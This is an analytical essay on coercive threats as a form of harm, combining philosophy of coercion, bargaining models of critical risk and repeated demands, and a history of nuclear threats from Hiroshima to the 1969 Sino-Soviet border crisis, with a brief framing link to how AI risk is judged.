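# Coercive threats as harm: what atomic diplomacy shows, and what follows for judging AI risk

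## What a threat is, and the ways it can cost its target

A coercive threat is a statement or signal that harm will follow unless the target does, or refrains from doing, something. Robbers, parents, courts and governments all make such threats, and since 1945 a few governments have been able to make them with nuclear weapons. In the standard philosophical example, a robber points a gun at a passer-by and tells her to hand over her wallet. If she does and he leaves without firing, what has she lost?

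A woman who is robbed at gunpoint but not shot loses her wallet. She also has a bad fright, may pay for taxis home for the next year, and for a minute or so faces some chance of dying. Whether such losses can ever add up to as much harm as being shot matters well beyond street crime, because nuclear-armed states have relied on threats for eighty years without carrying one out, and much of the danger people see in AI systems is likewise a probability of harm that has not yet happened.

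The fact that a weapon was never fired is poor evidence that little violence took place. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a kidnapping is still violent if the kidnapper collects his ransom and returns the victim unhurt. Denmark came through the Second World War almost intact by European standards, but violence still made the Danes submit. More broadly, Schelling distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into giving it. Brute force works only when it is used, whereas the power to hurt is most effective when held in reserve.

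### Threats, offers, warnings and hazards

In both threats and offers, one party says it will bring about some consequence if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "your money or your life" could come from a pharmaceutical company as well as from a man in an alley. The difference is that refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than they would normally be, while refusing an offer does not. A passer-by who refuses the man in the alley gets shot, whereas a customer who declines a package holiday goes without a holiday.

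A threat also needs an assurance, though it is often unspoken. The robber has to convey that he will not shoot if his victim pays. Schelling observed that without this assurance, the prospect of certain death may stun the victim but gives her no choice.

A warning reports a harm that the speaker is not using as leverage. Someone who tells the passer-by about armed men round the corner is warning her. A risk is a probability of harm, whatever its origin, and the expected harm is that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A pure risk is one that somebody imposes on another person but that never results in the harm. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is using it as leverage. Examples include a rotten bridge, a virus in a laboratory freezer, and an AI system that may fail dangerously.

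The same object can be both a hazard and a means of making threats. George Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) distinguishes the two. Even when no leader is making demands, missiles that crews can launch within minutes are dangerous because machines and people make errors.

Perkovich defines "threat" narrowly. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. He accepts only one, from September and October 2022. He classes most of the others as allusions, which remind an audience of the weapons and what they could do, or as gestures, which are moves of nuclear forces that the other side is meant to notice. For him, a threat requires an official statement backed by gestures or physical preparations, which together convey that nuclear use may be imminent if the adversary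 does not comply. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom he cites, would count any official suggestion that a state may use nuclear weapons if it does not get acceptable terms. The difference between 1 and 135 is thus largely a matter of definition. The looser usage has some merit for adding up harm, since a target that gives way to a hint loses just as much as one that gives way to an ultimatum.

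Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a target from acting. Compellence, Schelling's word, is coercion meant to make a target act, stop or give something up. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a podcast of the US Army War College, explains that compellence includes making an enemy abandon something already under way. The robber's threat is compellence, while a householder's sign about his shotgun is deterrence. Losses from compellence are easier to see, because something changes hands. A deterred target gives up an act it never performed, and an outsider may not know that it had the act in mind.

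Neither works unless the target believes it. Credibility is the target's estimate of the probability, *p*, that the coercer will carry out the threat if the target refuses. A threat made with a toy gun can have a *p* close to 1 if the target thinks the gun is real. According to Schelling in *The Art of Commitment*, it need not matter much how badly the coercer would hurt himself by following through, as long as he can make the other side believe him. The estimate is conditional, and real estimates take the same form. Perkovich recounts that in autumn 2022, US intelligence told President Biden that the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine was up to 50 percent if Russian lines failed dramatically and control of Crimea came into doubt.

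### Atomic diplomacy

Atomic diplomacy is the use of open or implied nuclear threats to get one's way in a dispute without detonating a weapon. It was tried as early as September 1945, when the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that unless the stalling stopped, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls this a crude sortie into atomic diplomacy. Molotov answered with dismissive jokes of his own to show the Americans that the bomb would not win them political concessions.

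The phrase "atomic diplomacy" was in use within a year, as a Soviet complaint. *Atom Bomb Diplomacy* (1946), an article in the Trotskyist magazine Fourth International, put the phrase in quotation marks in describing protests by the Moscow press and Stalin's diplomats against the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll. The tests took place during a United Nations dispute over the control of atomic energy, and the article interpreted them as a bargaining move. It also reported that a Soviet-licensed Berlin newspaper had rushed to declare the bomb a dud that had "lost its value as an argument in diplomatic talks".

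Historians associate the phrase with Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), which argues that the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki to make the Russians "more manageable", not to end the war with Japan. Scholars still debate this thesis. The bombings are an odd case of atomic diplomacy in the strict sense because the bombs did go off, though over a different country from the one they were supposedly meant to impress. Daniel Ellsberg, the American war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, claimed that states have used nuclear weapons as a man uses a gun when he points it at someone.

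### Worse off than what?

To harm someone, in the comparative sense, is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A threat supplies more than one candidate for "otherwise". Let *a* stand for how good it is for the passer-by to hand over the wallet once the robber has spoken, *b* for how good it is to refuse him, and *n* for how her evening would have gone had he made no proposal. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, whose scheme of 1975 *Coercive Offers* sets out, defined a threat as a proposal for which

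*n* > *a* > *b*

and an offer as one for which *a* > *b* = *n*. (A mixture of the two, the "throffer", has *a* > *n* > *b*: a bonus for working on Sunday and the sack for staying at home.) *Coercive Offers* objects that some offers are so poor that refusing beats accepting, so the scheme fails as a definition. It is still useful for sorting out the robber. Compare where the passer-by ends up, *a*, with *b*, and he seems to have done her no harm: she is alive, and by refusing she might have died. Compare *a* with *n* and she is short of a wallet. The comparison with *n* is the one that measures what the threat cost her, because *b* was the robber's own doing.

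Most later work on coercion derives from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Nozick holds roughly that P coerces Q when P, aiming to keep Q from some act, credibly tells her that he will make it less attractive than not acting, and she refrains partly for that reason. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts of this type "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by what changes for the person coerced. On Nozick's account, a target who defies the threat has not been coerced, though she may have been just as frightened as one who complies.

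Nozick measured the change against the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but recognized that this could mean two different baselines. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, because refusing leaves him no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what anyone has a right to expect. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, and the slave would presumably prefer the one without beatings.

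Philosophers disagree about which baseline separates a threat from an offer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utility that cuts off customers for not paying would then be issuing coercive threats, since the customers would prefer free electricity. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objects that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline, because a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer.

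The harm in the slave's case is easier to measure if we separate today's proposal from the practice of beating him. The practice harms him a great deal, but the proposal, compared with an ordinary day of his life, does him no harm and may even leave him better off. The same distinction applies to nuclear weapons. If a country has lived for decades within range of a rival's missiles, we can treat that danger as normal and count only what a new threat adds. Or we can compare the country's position with one in which the missiles were not there, and count the standing danger in full. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give very different totals, and people arguing about how much harm nuclear threats have done often switch between them.

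### Four costs, and a complaint about power

A threat can leave its target worse off in four ways than if it had never been made. One is the concession cost, *c*, which is what the target loses by complying, such as a wallet, a province, or a place at a conference table. Only targets that give in incur it. It is distinct from the threatened damage, *D*, which is what the target would lose if the coercer carried out the threat.

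A threat frightens anyone who believes it, even partly, including people who go on to refuse to comply. Perkovich thinks that the fear of nuclear war exceeds what multiplying its probability by its consequences would yield, and that leaders may be able to exploit the excess fear.

Precaution costs are what people spend or forgo to protect themselves against a harm that may not come. They can fall on people who were not threatened themselves, such as neighbours who hear about a robbery and stop going out after dark. An example among states is arms racing, which Perkovich names as a possible effect of nuclear postures even in peacetime, when no one is making a specific demand.

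The remaining burden is the chance of execution, meaning the real probability that the threatened harm happens, whether by decision or by accident. This probability can be completely different from what the target believes it to be. A robber with a toy gun can take a passer-by's wallet, frighten her and leave her taking taxis for a year, even though she was never at risk of being shot. If she mistakes a loaded gun for a toy, she may suffer none of these effects and still be killed. If the loaded gun does not go off, philosophers disagree about whether the exposure harmed her in its own right (a risk-harm) or whether only the injury would have (an outcome-harm).

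A target can also complain of domination, even when all four entries are zero. Domination is being subject to another person's unchecked power to harm, whether or not that person uses it. John Locke, writing in 1689 about absolute rulers, thought a man "in a much worse condition" under the arbitrary power of one person who commands a hundred thousand men than under that of a hundred thousand separate individuals. A slave with a mild master may concede little, fear little and go unbeaten for years, but he is still at the master's mercy. Domination requires no demand, and therefore no threat. It concerns the relation between the two people more than anything either has lost, so it is hard to count alongside a loss such as a stolen wallet.

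### "As damaging as the act"

The claim that a threat does as much damage as the act can mean three things, and it may be true in some senses but not others. Suppose a bullet would lower the passer-by's well-being by 1,000 units, while the loss of her wallet, the fright and the taxis together lower it by 5. These numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

Applied to one victim, the claim compares 5 with 1,000. The question is whether the threat leaves her as badly off as she would have been if the robber had fired.

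The total loss from threats is the sum of the losses to everyone they affect. If the robber holds up 300 people and shoots none of them, together they lose 1,500. That is more than the loss from one shooting but far less than the 300,000 lost in 300 shootings, so anyone making a claim about totals has to state which of the two they are comparing with.

If the claim is about expected harm, we assess it before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose each hold-up carries a 1 in 100 chance that the gun goes off. The expected harm from a bullet is then 10, and the passer-by's expected loss rises from 5 to 15. Most of that loss comes from a shot that will probably not be fired. When *D* is the destruction of a city, even a very small probability of it can outweigh everything else in the sum, so a nuclear threat could look grave beforehand even if its target ends up losing little.

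How much damage a threat does is a separate question from whether threatening is as *wrong* as acting. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that coercion invalidates consent to sex and medical treatment. By the same reasoning, the robber has no more right to an empty wallet than to a full one. The merchant's higher prices, however, may cost his customers far more than a wallet without wronging any of them, and a court that threatens burglars with prison means to impose a real burden on them and is usually within its rights.

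Some theories define threats in moral terms. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the usual starting point for this approach, holds that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she *ought* to be, and that it coerces if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This definition handles the slave owner case well, but it makes justified coercion, such as ordinary law enforcement, hard to describe. It also means we can't ask how much a threat harms its target without first deciding what the target was owed. A baseline free of moral terms lets us assess the harm without deciding this, but it doesn't determine who was in the right.

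## How a threat extracts concessions

Compared with not being robbed, the passer-by at gunpoint loses *c* if she hands over her wallet. If she refuses, she loses *D* if the robber shoots and nothing if he walks away. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) modelled such encounters as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it.

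Bargaining starts with a demand. If the aim is compellence, the demand needs a date, because "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes" (Schelling, 1966, *Arms and Influence*). It must also make clear what the target has to do. When the Johnson administration tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South, officials listed specific demands in internal papers but never spelled them out to Hanoi, according to Ellsberg (1970) in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*. The coercer backs the demand with a threat of damage *D* and may describe that damage or leave it to the imagination. The target then uses her estimate *p* to weigh what she would lose by giving in against the risk of holding out.

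Schelling observed that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly. The coercer benefits only if someone weighs the threatened suffering against the concession and changes her behaviour to avoid it. This is what Schelling meant by calling the power to hurt "bargaining power".

### The most that one threat can extract

Refusing costs the target *D* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is *pD*. Complying costs her *c* for certain. A target who minds only her expected loss therefore complies when

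*c* < *pD*

This is Steiner's ordering, *n* > *a* > *b*, in different notation. Complying leaves her at *n* − *c* (Steiner's *a*), and refusing leaves her, on average, at *n* − *pD* (Steiner's *b*), so the ordering holds whenever 0 < *c* < *pD*.

A coercer who knows her estimate and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand will ask for slightly less than *pD*, because she will refuse any demand above *pD*. With *D* = 100 and *p* = 0.2, the most he can extract is 20. Even if she is certain that he will carry out the threat, he can't get more than *D*. For a target of this kind, the concession to a single threat is therefore smaller than the harm threatened, and usually much smaller.

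Dividing both sides of the rule by *D* shows that the target complies when *p* is greater than *c*/*D*. That ratio is her critical risk, the probability of punishment at which she is indifferent between giving in and holding out. A demand for 15 backed by a threat of 100 has a critical risk of 0.15, so a target who puts *p* at 0.2 complies. If the demand rises to 25, the critical risk rises to 0.25 and she refuses.

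The term is Ellsberg's. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied it to a Soviet government deciding whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack or wait. The critical risk was the probability of an American strike at which the two options would look equally good. Let *A* be what the riskier option gains over the safer one if the danger does not come, and *B* what it loses if it does. The critical risk is then

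*A* / (*A* + *B*)

Refusing is the riskier option for the passer-by, as waiting was for the Soviet planners. It saves her *c* if the robber is bluffing and leaves her *D* − *c* worse off if he isn't, so the formula becomes *c* / (*c* + *D* − *c*), or *c*/*D*.

A coercer can work on either side of the inequality, by making the target surer of punishment or by making it less harmful to give in. In his 1970 paper, Ellsberg used this to explain why American threats succeeded against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and failed against North Vietnam, a far weaker opponent, two years later. Soviet leaders could take their missiles out of Cuba without endangering their own survival, and Kennedy made the demand easier to accept by privately telling them that American missiles would leave Turkey. The threat was also easy to believe, because American aircraft could attack the missile sites and Congress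 and the allies supported the president. Hanoi's leaders saw the war in the South as vital, so they would have had to be very sure of ruin before giving it up. They also had reason to doubt the threat, since Lyndon Johnson was running for re-election against a man who wanted to bomb them. Their critical risk was therefore high and their estimate of *p* was low, and Washington could do little to change either.

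### What the target gets for complying

So far, compliance has bought complete safety. But the assurance that comes with a threat may be only partly good. Suppose that a probability *q* of the same harm remains after the target gives in. Complying now costs her *c* + *qD*, and she does it only if that is less than *pD*. The most the coercer can extract falls to

(*p* − *q*)*D*

With *D* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.05, the limit drops from 20 to 15. If the target concedes 15, she still faces an expected loss of 5, so her total expected loss remains 20. Poor assurance therefore reduces what the coercer can extract without making the target better off.

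If *q* equals *p*, he can extract nothing, however bad *D* is, because complying would not make the target any safer. Now suppose that weapons might go off by accident, and that this adds three percentage points to the danger whether or not the target complies. Both *p* and *q* rise by 0.03 and the difference between them stays the same, so the accident risk puts the target in more danger but doesn't increase what her opponent can demand.

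### Using the same threat again

A target may also want assurance that the coercer won't come back with another demand, which is harder to give. Just as a blackmailer can keep a copy of a photograph he sells, a government that wins a concession with its nuclear arsenal still has the arsenal and can threaten again.

A successful threat also takes very little from the coercer. The lecture *Credible Commitments* points out that a promise burdens the person who made it when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. Someone who paid people to obey him would eventually run out of money, but a robber whose victims all comply doesn't have to use his bullets.

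Suppose a coercer makes six demands in a row, each backed by the same threat, with *D* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0. If the target judges each demand separately, she will concede up to 20 each time, for a total of up to 120, which is more than the 100 she would have lost if he had carried out the threat at the start.

Refusing all six would have been cheaper on average. If the harm can happen only once, the chance that she gets through six refusals unharmed is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 0.26. Her expected loss is

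100 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 74

Her mistake was to ignore the later demands. If she refuses now and he carries out the threat, she loses 100 but escapes those demands. If *V* is her expected loss from them, her total expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × *V* if she refuses and *c* + *V* if she complies, so she should comply only if *c* is less than 0.2 × (100 − *V*). At the sixth demand, *V* is zero and her limit is 20. At the fifth, *V* is 20 and her limit is 16. The limit is lower still at each earlier demand.

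| Demand | Most she pays if she judges it alone | Most she pays if she foresees all six |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 6.6 |
| Second | 20 | 8.2 |
| Third | 20 | 10.2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 12.8 |
| Fifth | 20 | 16.0 |
| Sixth | 20 | 20.0 |
| Total | 120 | 73.8 |

If she has foresight, her total equals the expected loss from refusing every demand. More demands would bring it closer to 100 but never past it, whereas a shortsighted target's total has no limit.

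A target who keeps conceding to avoid a harm that could have happened only once can therefore lose more than she would have from the harm itself, even if no single concession is worse than the harm. She need not be stupid to do this, since the coercer may have assured her each time that this demand was the last, or she may have had no way of knowing how many would follow. As with the 300 hold-ups, the result also depends on comparing many threats with one act. If the harm could happen afresh at every refusal, she would lose 120 in expectation by refusing all six demands, and 600 if the harm happened all six times.

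### Making a ruinous threat believable

The arithmetic so far takes *p* as given, but for the worst threats a high *p* is hard to achieve. Ellsberg noted in his lecture that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat implausible. He listed four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or seem irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler seemed irrational because he was. How much a threat needs such remedies depends on what it protects. Schelling suggested, as a first approximation, that threats to defend a country's own territory are credible even if unspoken, while threats to defend anywhere else have to be made credible.

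Nuclear threats between nuclear powers are the extreme case, since carrying one out may destroy the country that made it. Schelling's answer, in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), is that the coercer can take steps that might lead to disaster, and keep taking them until the other side gives way. He does not have to convince anyone that he would choose disaster. An illustration in History News Network has two captives at the edge of a cliff, where pushing one over would doom both and whichever of them does not give in gets a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other, but one can raise the risk that both fall by dancing towards the edge.

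Suppose each of them would lose 1,000 in a fall, and that the dancer would lose 50 by giving in and his companion 30. Their critical risks are then 5 percent and 3 percent. If the dancing carries a 4 percent chance of a fall, the dancer will accept that risk but his companion won't, so the companion should give in. The dancer uses the risk of losing 1,000 to win a concession worth 30. When *D* is enormous, a small probability of disaster is enough to make people give in, and the concession can be a tiny fraction of the damage both sides have in mind.

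*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (mutually assured destruction) casts doubt on earlier analyses that concluded the side with the higher critical risk always wins. The paper uses game theory to model a crisis in which neither side knows exactly how much the other will risk. In a newer model, *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the risk comes from conventional fighting. Two states dispute something that neither would start a nuclear war over, but they risk nuclear war anyway by fighting for it with conventional weapons.

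Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) argue that a strategist should use the smallest threat that will work, because a threat may fail or the threatened action may happen by accident. If threats always worked, he could threaten the worst thing he could think of and never have to do it. An overstated threat is also less likely to be believed. A threatened loss of 1,000 that the target gives a 1 percent chance of happening can extract a concession worth 10, half as much as a threatened loss of 100 that she gives a 20 percent chance.

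### Threats that set the terms of a bargain

The limit of *pD* assumes that the coercer makes a fixed demand and the target can only accept or refuse it, but often the target can bargain. The mathematician John Nash worked out a general solution for bargaining in 1950, and his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended it to cases in which threats can play a role.

In this model each side first commits itself to what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats fix the point from which both sides measure their gains from a deal, and the solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Take a case of pure extortion, in which carrying out the threat would cost the target *D* and the coercer *k*. If she pays him *x* to prevent it, she is better off by *D* − *x* than if he had gone ahead, and he is better off by *x* + *k*. The product of these is largest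 when

*x* = (*D* − *k*) / 2

With *D* = 100 and *k* = 20, she pays 40, which leaves each of them 60 better off than if he had carried out the threat. Although she is sure he would have carried it out, she pays well under 100 because he also needs the deal and she gets half the benefit of making it. If carrying out the threat would cost him nothing, she would still pay only 50.

The formula also shows that a threat's usefulness in a negotiation depends on how much more it would harm the target than the person making it. If carrying it out would hurt both equally, it extracts nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likens the payoffs of extortion to those of bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides prefer a payment to the worst outcome. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, extortion differs because the victim ends up below *n* even if she surrenders.

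Nash's solution relies on each side being bound to carry out its threat if bargaining fails, even though it may then prefer not to. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to two parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in that setting. But two governments in a nuclear crisis have no court to enforce their contracts.

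### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both parties are highly rational and know each other's preferences fully, which rules out bluffs like the robber's toy gun. Governments try to prove they are serious by doing things a bluffer would find expensive. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, analyses one example, mobilisation. A state pays for it whatever happens, and it also makes the state more likely to fight by improving its chances in a war.

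Few people are indifferent between losing 20 and a one in five chance of losing 100. Suppose a target feels losses in proportion to their square, so that losing 20 is four times as bad as losing 10. She would then pay up to about 45 to escape that gamble, more than double the limit of 20. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) presents a model in which being tougher always raises the risk that talks collapse, and there too the more risk-averse side ends up with a smaller share. Risk aversion raises the limit above *pD* but not above *D*, because even a cautious target won't knowingly pay more than *D* to avoid a mere chance of losing *D*.

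But pride and reputation usually reduce what a target will concede. Suppose she would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the threatened harm. If giving in would humiliate her by the equivalent of 10, she will hand over only 10, though her total loss from complying is still 20. She may refuse even a trivial demand if giving in would encourage others to threaten her. The coercer may also carry out a threat at a loss to himself so that the next target believes him. Emotions matter too. McDermott, writing on nuclear brinkmanship, argues that they bring chance into bargaining in ways that contradict the cost-benefit assumptions behind deterrence theory.

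Coercers rarely know exactly how much a target will concede. Suppose half of all targets would concede up to 10 units and half up to 20. Every target would accept a demand for 10. Demanding 20 would gain the same amount on average, but half the targets would refuse, and the coercer must then carry out his threat or abandon it. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, treats this trade-off as central to coercive diplomacy: bigger demands carry a bigger risk of war, and the coercer may have to back down to avoid it.

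Backing down hurts the coercer's credibility, while carrying out the threat brings the consequences of the act itself. The United States carried out its threat in Vietnam, bombing the North for three years from 1965 without getting what it wanted. By 1970 Ellsberg thought that theorists of coercion had greatly overrated how clearly governments can signal to one another, because they treated each crisis as a duel between two leaders and left out the politics on both sides. A target can also weaken a threat gradually without openly defying it. Schelling credited the invention of these "salami tactics" to a child who is told not to go in the water. The child puts only his feet in, then goes a little further at a time until he is swimming out of sight, because no single step is worth a punishment.

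This makes the rule hard to test on real crises. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser count only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which 30 percent succeeded. They point out that states choose whether to enter a confrontation and whether to stay in it. Those that expect to lose tend to give way early. So unless a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the two governments are likely to be well matched in power and commitment by the time one openly makes it, and their stakes and arsenals are a poor guide to which will back down.

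## What nuclear threats have obtained since 1945

Ten nuclear compellent threats in eighty years is far fewer than Daniel Ellsberg implied. In his introduction to *Protest and Survive*, a collection of essays against nuclear arms, Ellsberg (1981) wrote that the United States had used its nuclear weapons "again and again" since Nagasaki, the way someone uses a gun by pointing it. According to him, every president from Truman to Reagan, with the possible exception of Ford, had considered starting a nuclear war, or ordered serious preparations for one, during a crisis.

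Ellsberg's list has twelve entries. It begins with the B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and ends with Carter's warning in 1980 that the Soviet Union should keep out of the Persian Gulf. Only two of the twelve, the Cuban missile crisis and Nixon's threats over Vietnam, also appear on Downes and Glaser's list of ten. They count a case only if a nuclear-armed state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons if the target refused. The B-29s don't qualify because Truman sent them as a deterrent. He told reporters in November 1950 that he was considering nuclear weapons in Korea, but he didn't demand anything. The 1954 case doesn't qualify either, because Ellsberg says Secretary of State John Foster Dulles secretly offered an ally, France, three nuclear weapons to save its garrison at Dien Bien Phu.

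Ellsberg's list mixes threats with plans. A secret order to prepare a nuclear strike can't extract a concession from people who never hear about it. Ellsberg anticipated this objection and said that Washington often made sure the Soviets did hear. He also left open whether the nuclear part of these threats changed anyone's behaviour. His main concern was that presidents believed it had, and so kept making threats and buying weapons to back them up. He could be right about that even if the targets gave up nothing.

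### Japan, Eastern Europe and Iran

Japan's surrender is the largest concession anyone has credited to a nuclear threat. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused, without saying how. On 6 August an American atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima, and Truman warned that more would follow unless Japan accepted the terms. On 9 August a second bomb killed another 35,000 in Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

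Downes and Glaser count Japan's surrender as a success for nuclear compellence, because after Hiroshima the Japanese cabinet had to weigh what the next bombs would do. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. The Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and the cabinet remained split until the emperor intervened. Downes and Glaser think that the bombs played at least a significant part, but that it may be impossible to say whether the bombs or the invasion influenced him more. Japan's surrender shows little about what threats can do by themselves, because the United States had just destroyed one city and destroyed another while it waited for an answer. Japanese leaders therefore had little reason to doubt that it would continue.

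Alperovitz, who saw the bombs as a message to Moscow, argued that Truman put off meeting Stalin until scientists were ready to test the bomb, because he expected it to strengthen his position in the dispute over Eastern Europe. Critics such as the historian Barton Bernstein reply that American leaders had always meant to use the bomb to end the war and saw its effect on the Soviets as a bonus. Whatever the motive, the Soviets conceded very little. In August 1945 Bulgaria's Soviet-backed government postponed an election after Western protests, but held it in November and won. The London talks at which Byrnes joked about the bomb in his hip pocket ended without agreement, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe tightened over the next few years.

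Truman claimed a much bigger success in Iran, but there is no good reason to count the episode as a nuclear threat. Soviet troops stayed in the north of the country after the war and supported separatist governments there. According to Senator Henry Jackson, who spoke to Time magazine in 1980, Truman said he had summoned the Soviet ambassador in 1946 and given the troops 48 hours to leave, warning, "We're going to drop it on you". They supposedly moved within 24. Ellsberg repeats the story but also reports the doubts of the defence analyst Barry Blechman, who found at least seven occasions on which Truman spoke of his ultimatum, none of them before 1960. The versions were inconsistent and no other evidence supported them. The withdrawal took until May, and Moscow was negotiating with Iran for an oil concession at the time.

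### Korea and the Taiwan Strait

Dulles told a similar story about Korea. In January 1956 he said in Life magazine that three years earlier he had sent Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China unless the talks to end the Korean War made rapid progress. He thought it "a pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked. The two sides did sign an armistice in July 1953, after China and North Korea gave way on the main remaining issue and agreed that prisoners could refuse to return home.

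Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, calls this claim "doubly deceptive". Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year. His version drew attention to Eisenhower's six months of the war and away from Truman's two and a half years, when Washington had also tried to use the bomb for diplomacy. It also started an argument about whether the threat had worked, which distracted people from asking what the government had done.

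Downes and Glaser go further and classify Korea in 1953 as a demand without a nuclear threat, because they find no convincing evidence that Dulles's warning reached Beijing by any of the supposed routes. Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war, as *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) notes, and the Chinese may have guessed this without receiving any message. But Stalin died in March 1953, and many historians think his successors' wish to end the war explains the armistice better.

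Dingman's history of the Berlin bombers suggests how such beliefs take hold. In 1948 the press described their flight as a training mission, and the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. At the time, American officials doubted that sending them had done much to settle the crisis. As memories of the details faded, officials came to think it had worked, and in July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, they ordered the air force to do the same again. Dingman's account supports Ellsberg's claim that leaders kept making nuclear threats partly because they credited earlier ones with results that had other causes.

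The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958 were about small islands just off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held after losing the mainland to the Communists. American threats aimed to keep Beijing from invading, so they were deterrence. In 1958 Eisenhower secretly told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan for nuclear strikes if China tried to take the island of Quemoy. Ellsberg cites the abrupt end of China's daily shelling as an apparent success, although China kept shelling every other day for about twenty years. Beijing gave up only an invasion it may never have intended. It even gained territory in the earlier crisis, because the Nationalists evacuated the Dachen Islands in February 1955.

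American threats also seem to have helped persuade Mao Zedong to build a bomb. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reply that Mao's decision was mainly a response to American nuclear threats on several occasions in the early 1950s. The Taiwan Strait can explain only part of this, because Mao made the decision in January 1955, during the first crisis there. Eisenhower's best-known threat came two months later, when he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons as one would use a bullet. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the Korean War must have mattered a good deal too. Whether Dulles's warning ever reached Mao may not have made much difference, since he had heard Truman discuss the bomb in public and could see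 the American bases around him.

### The Soviet threats to China in 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was on very bad terms with the Soviet Union. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. Moscow wanted Beijing to resume negotiations over the border but didn't demand that China give up any land. Beijing ignored repeated approaches and insisted that the Soviets first acknowledge that the existing border rested on "unequal treaties".

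Downes and Glaser identify two Soviet threats in support of this demand. In June, nuclear-capable bombers in the Soviet Far East practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. Mao wasn't moved, probably because he thought Moscow didn't care enough about the border to start a war. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking the United States, foreign communist parties and their Eastern European allies how they would react to a nuclear strike on China's facilities. CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about this on 27 August.

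Chinese leaders took the second threat seriously enough to begin organising the evacuation of the big cities. In September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, but the meeting eased tensions only briefly. Kosygin had not ruled out a strike, and no Soviet officials came to meet his plane in Moscow, which made the Chinese suspect that his colleagues disagreed with him. They expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. On 7 October, after no attack had come, they agreed to return to negotiations without conditions.

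China therefore dropped its precondition and entered talks. It then refused to yield anything, and Moscow made most of the concessions, so Sechser and Fuhrmann consider the case at best a "feeble" success for nuclear coercion. Downes and Glaser answer that the Soviets had demanded only talks, got them, and stopped threatening. Both descriptions are accurate. They differ over whether to judge the outcome against what the Soviets demanded or what they ultimately wanted.

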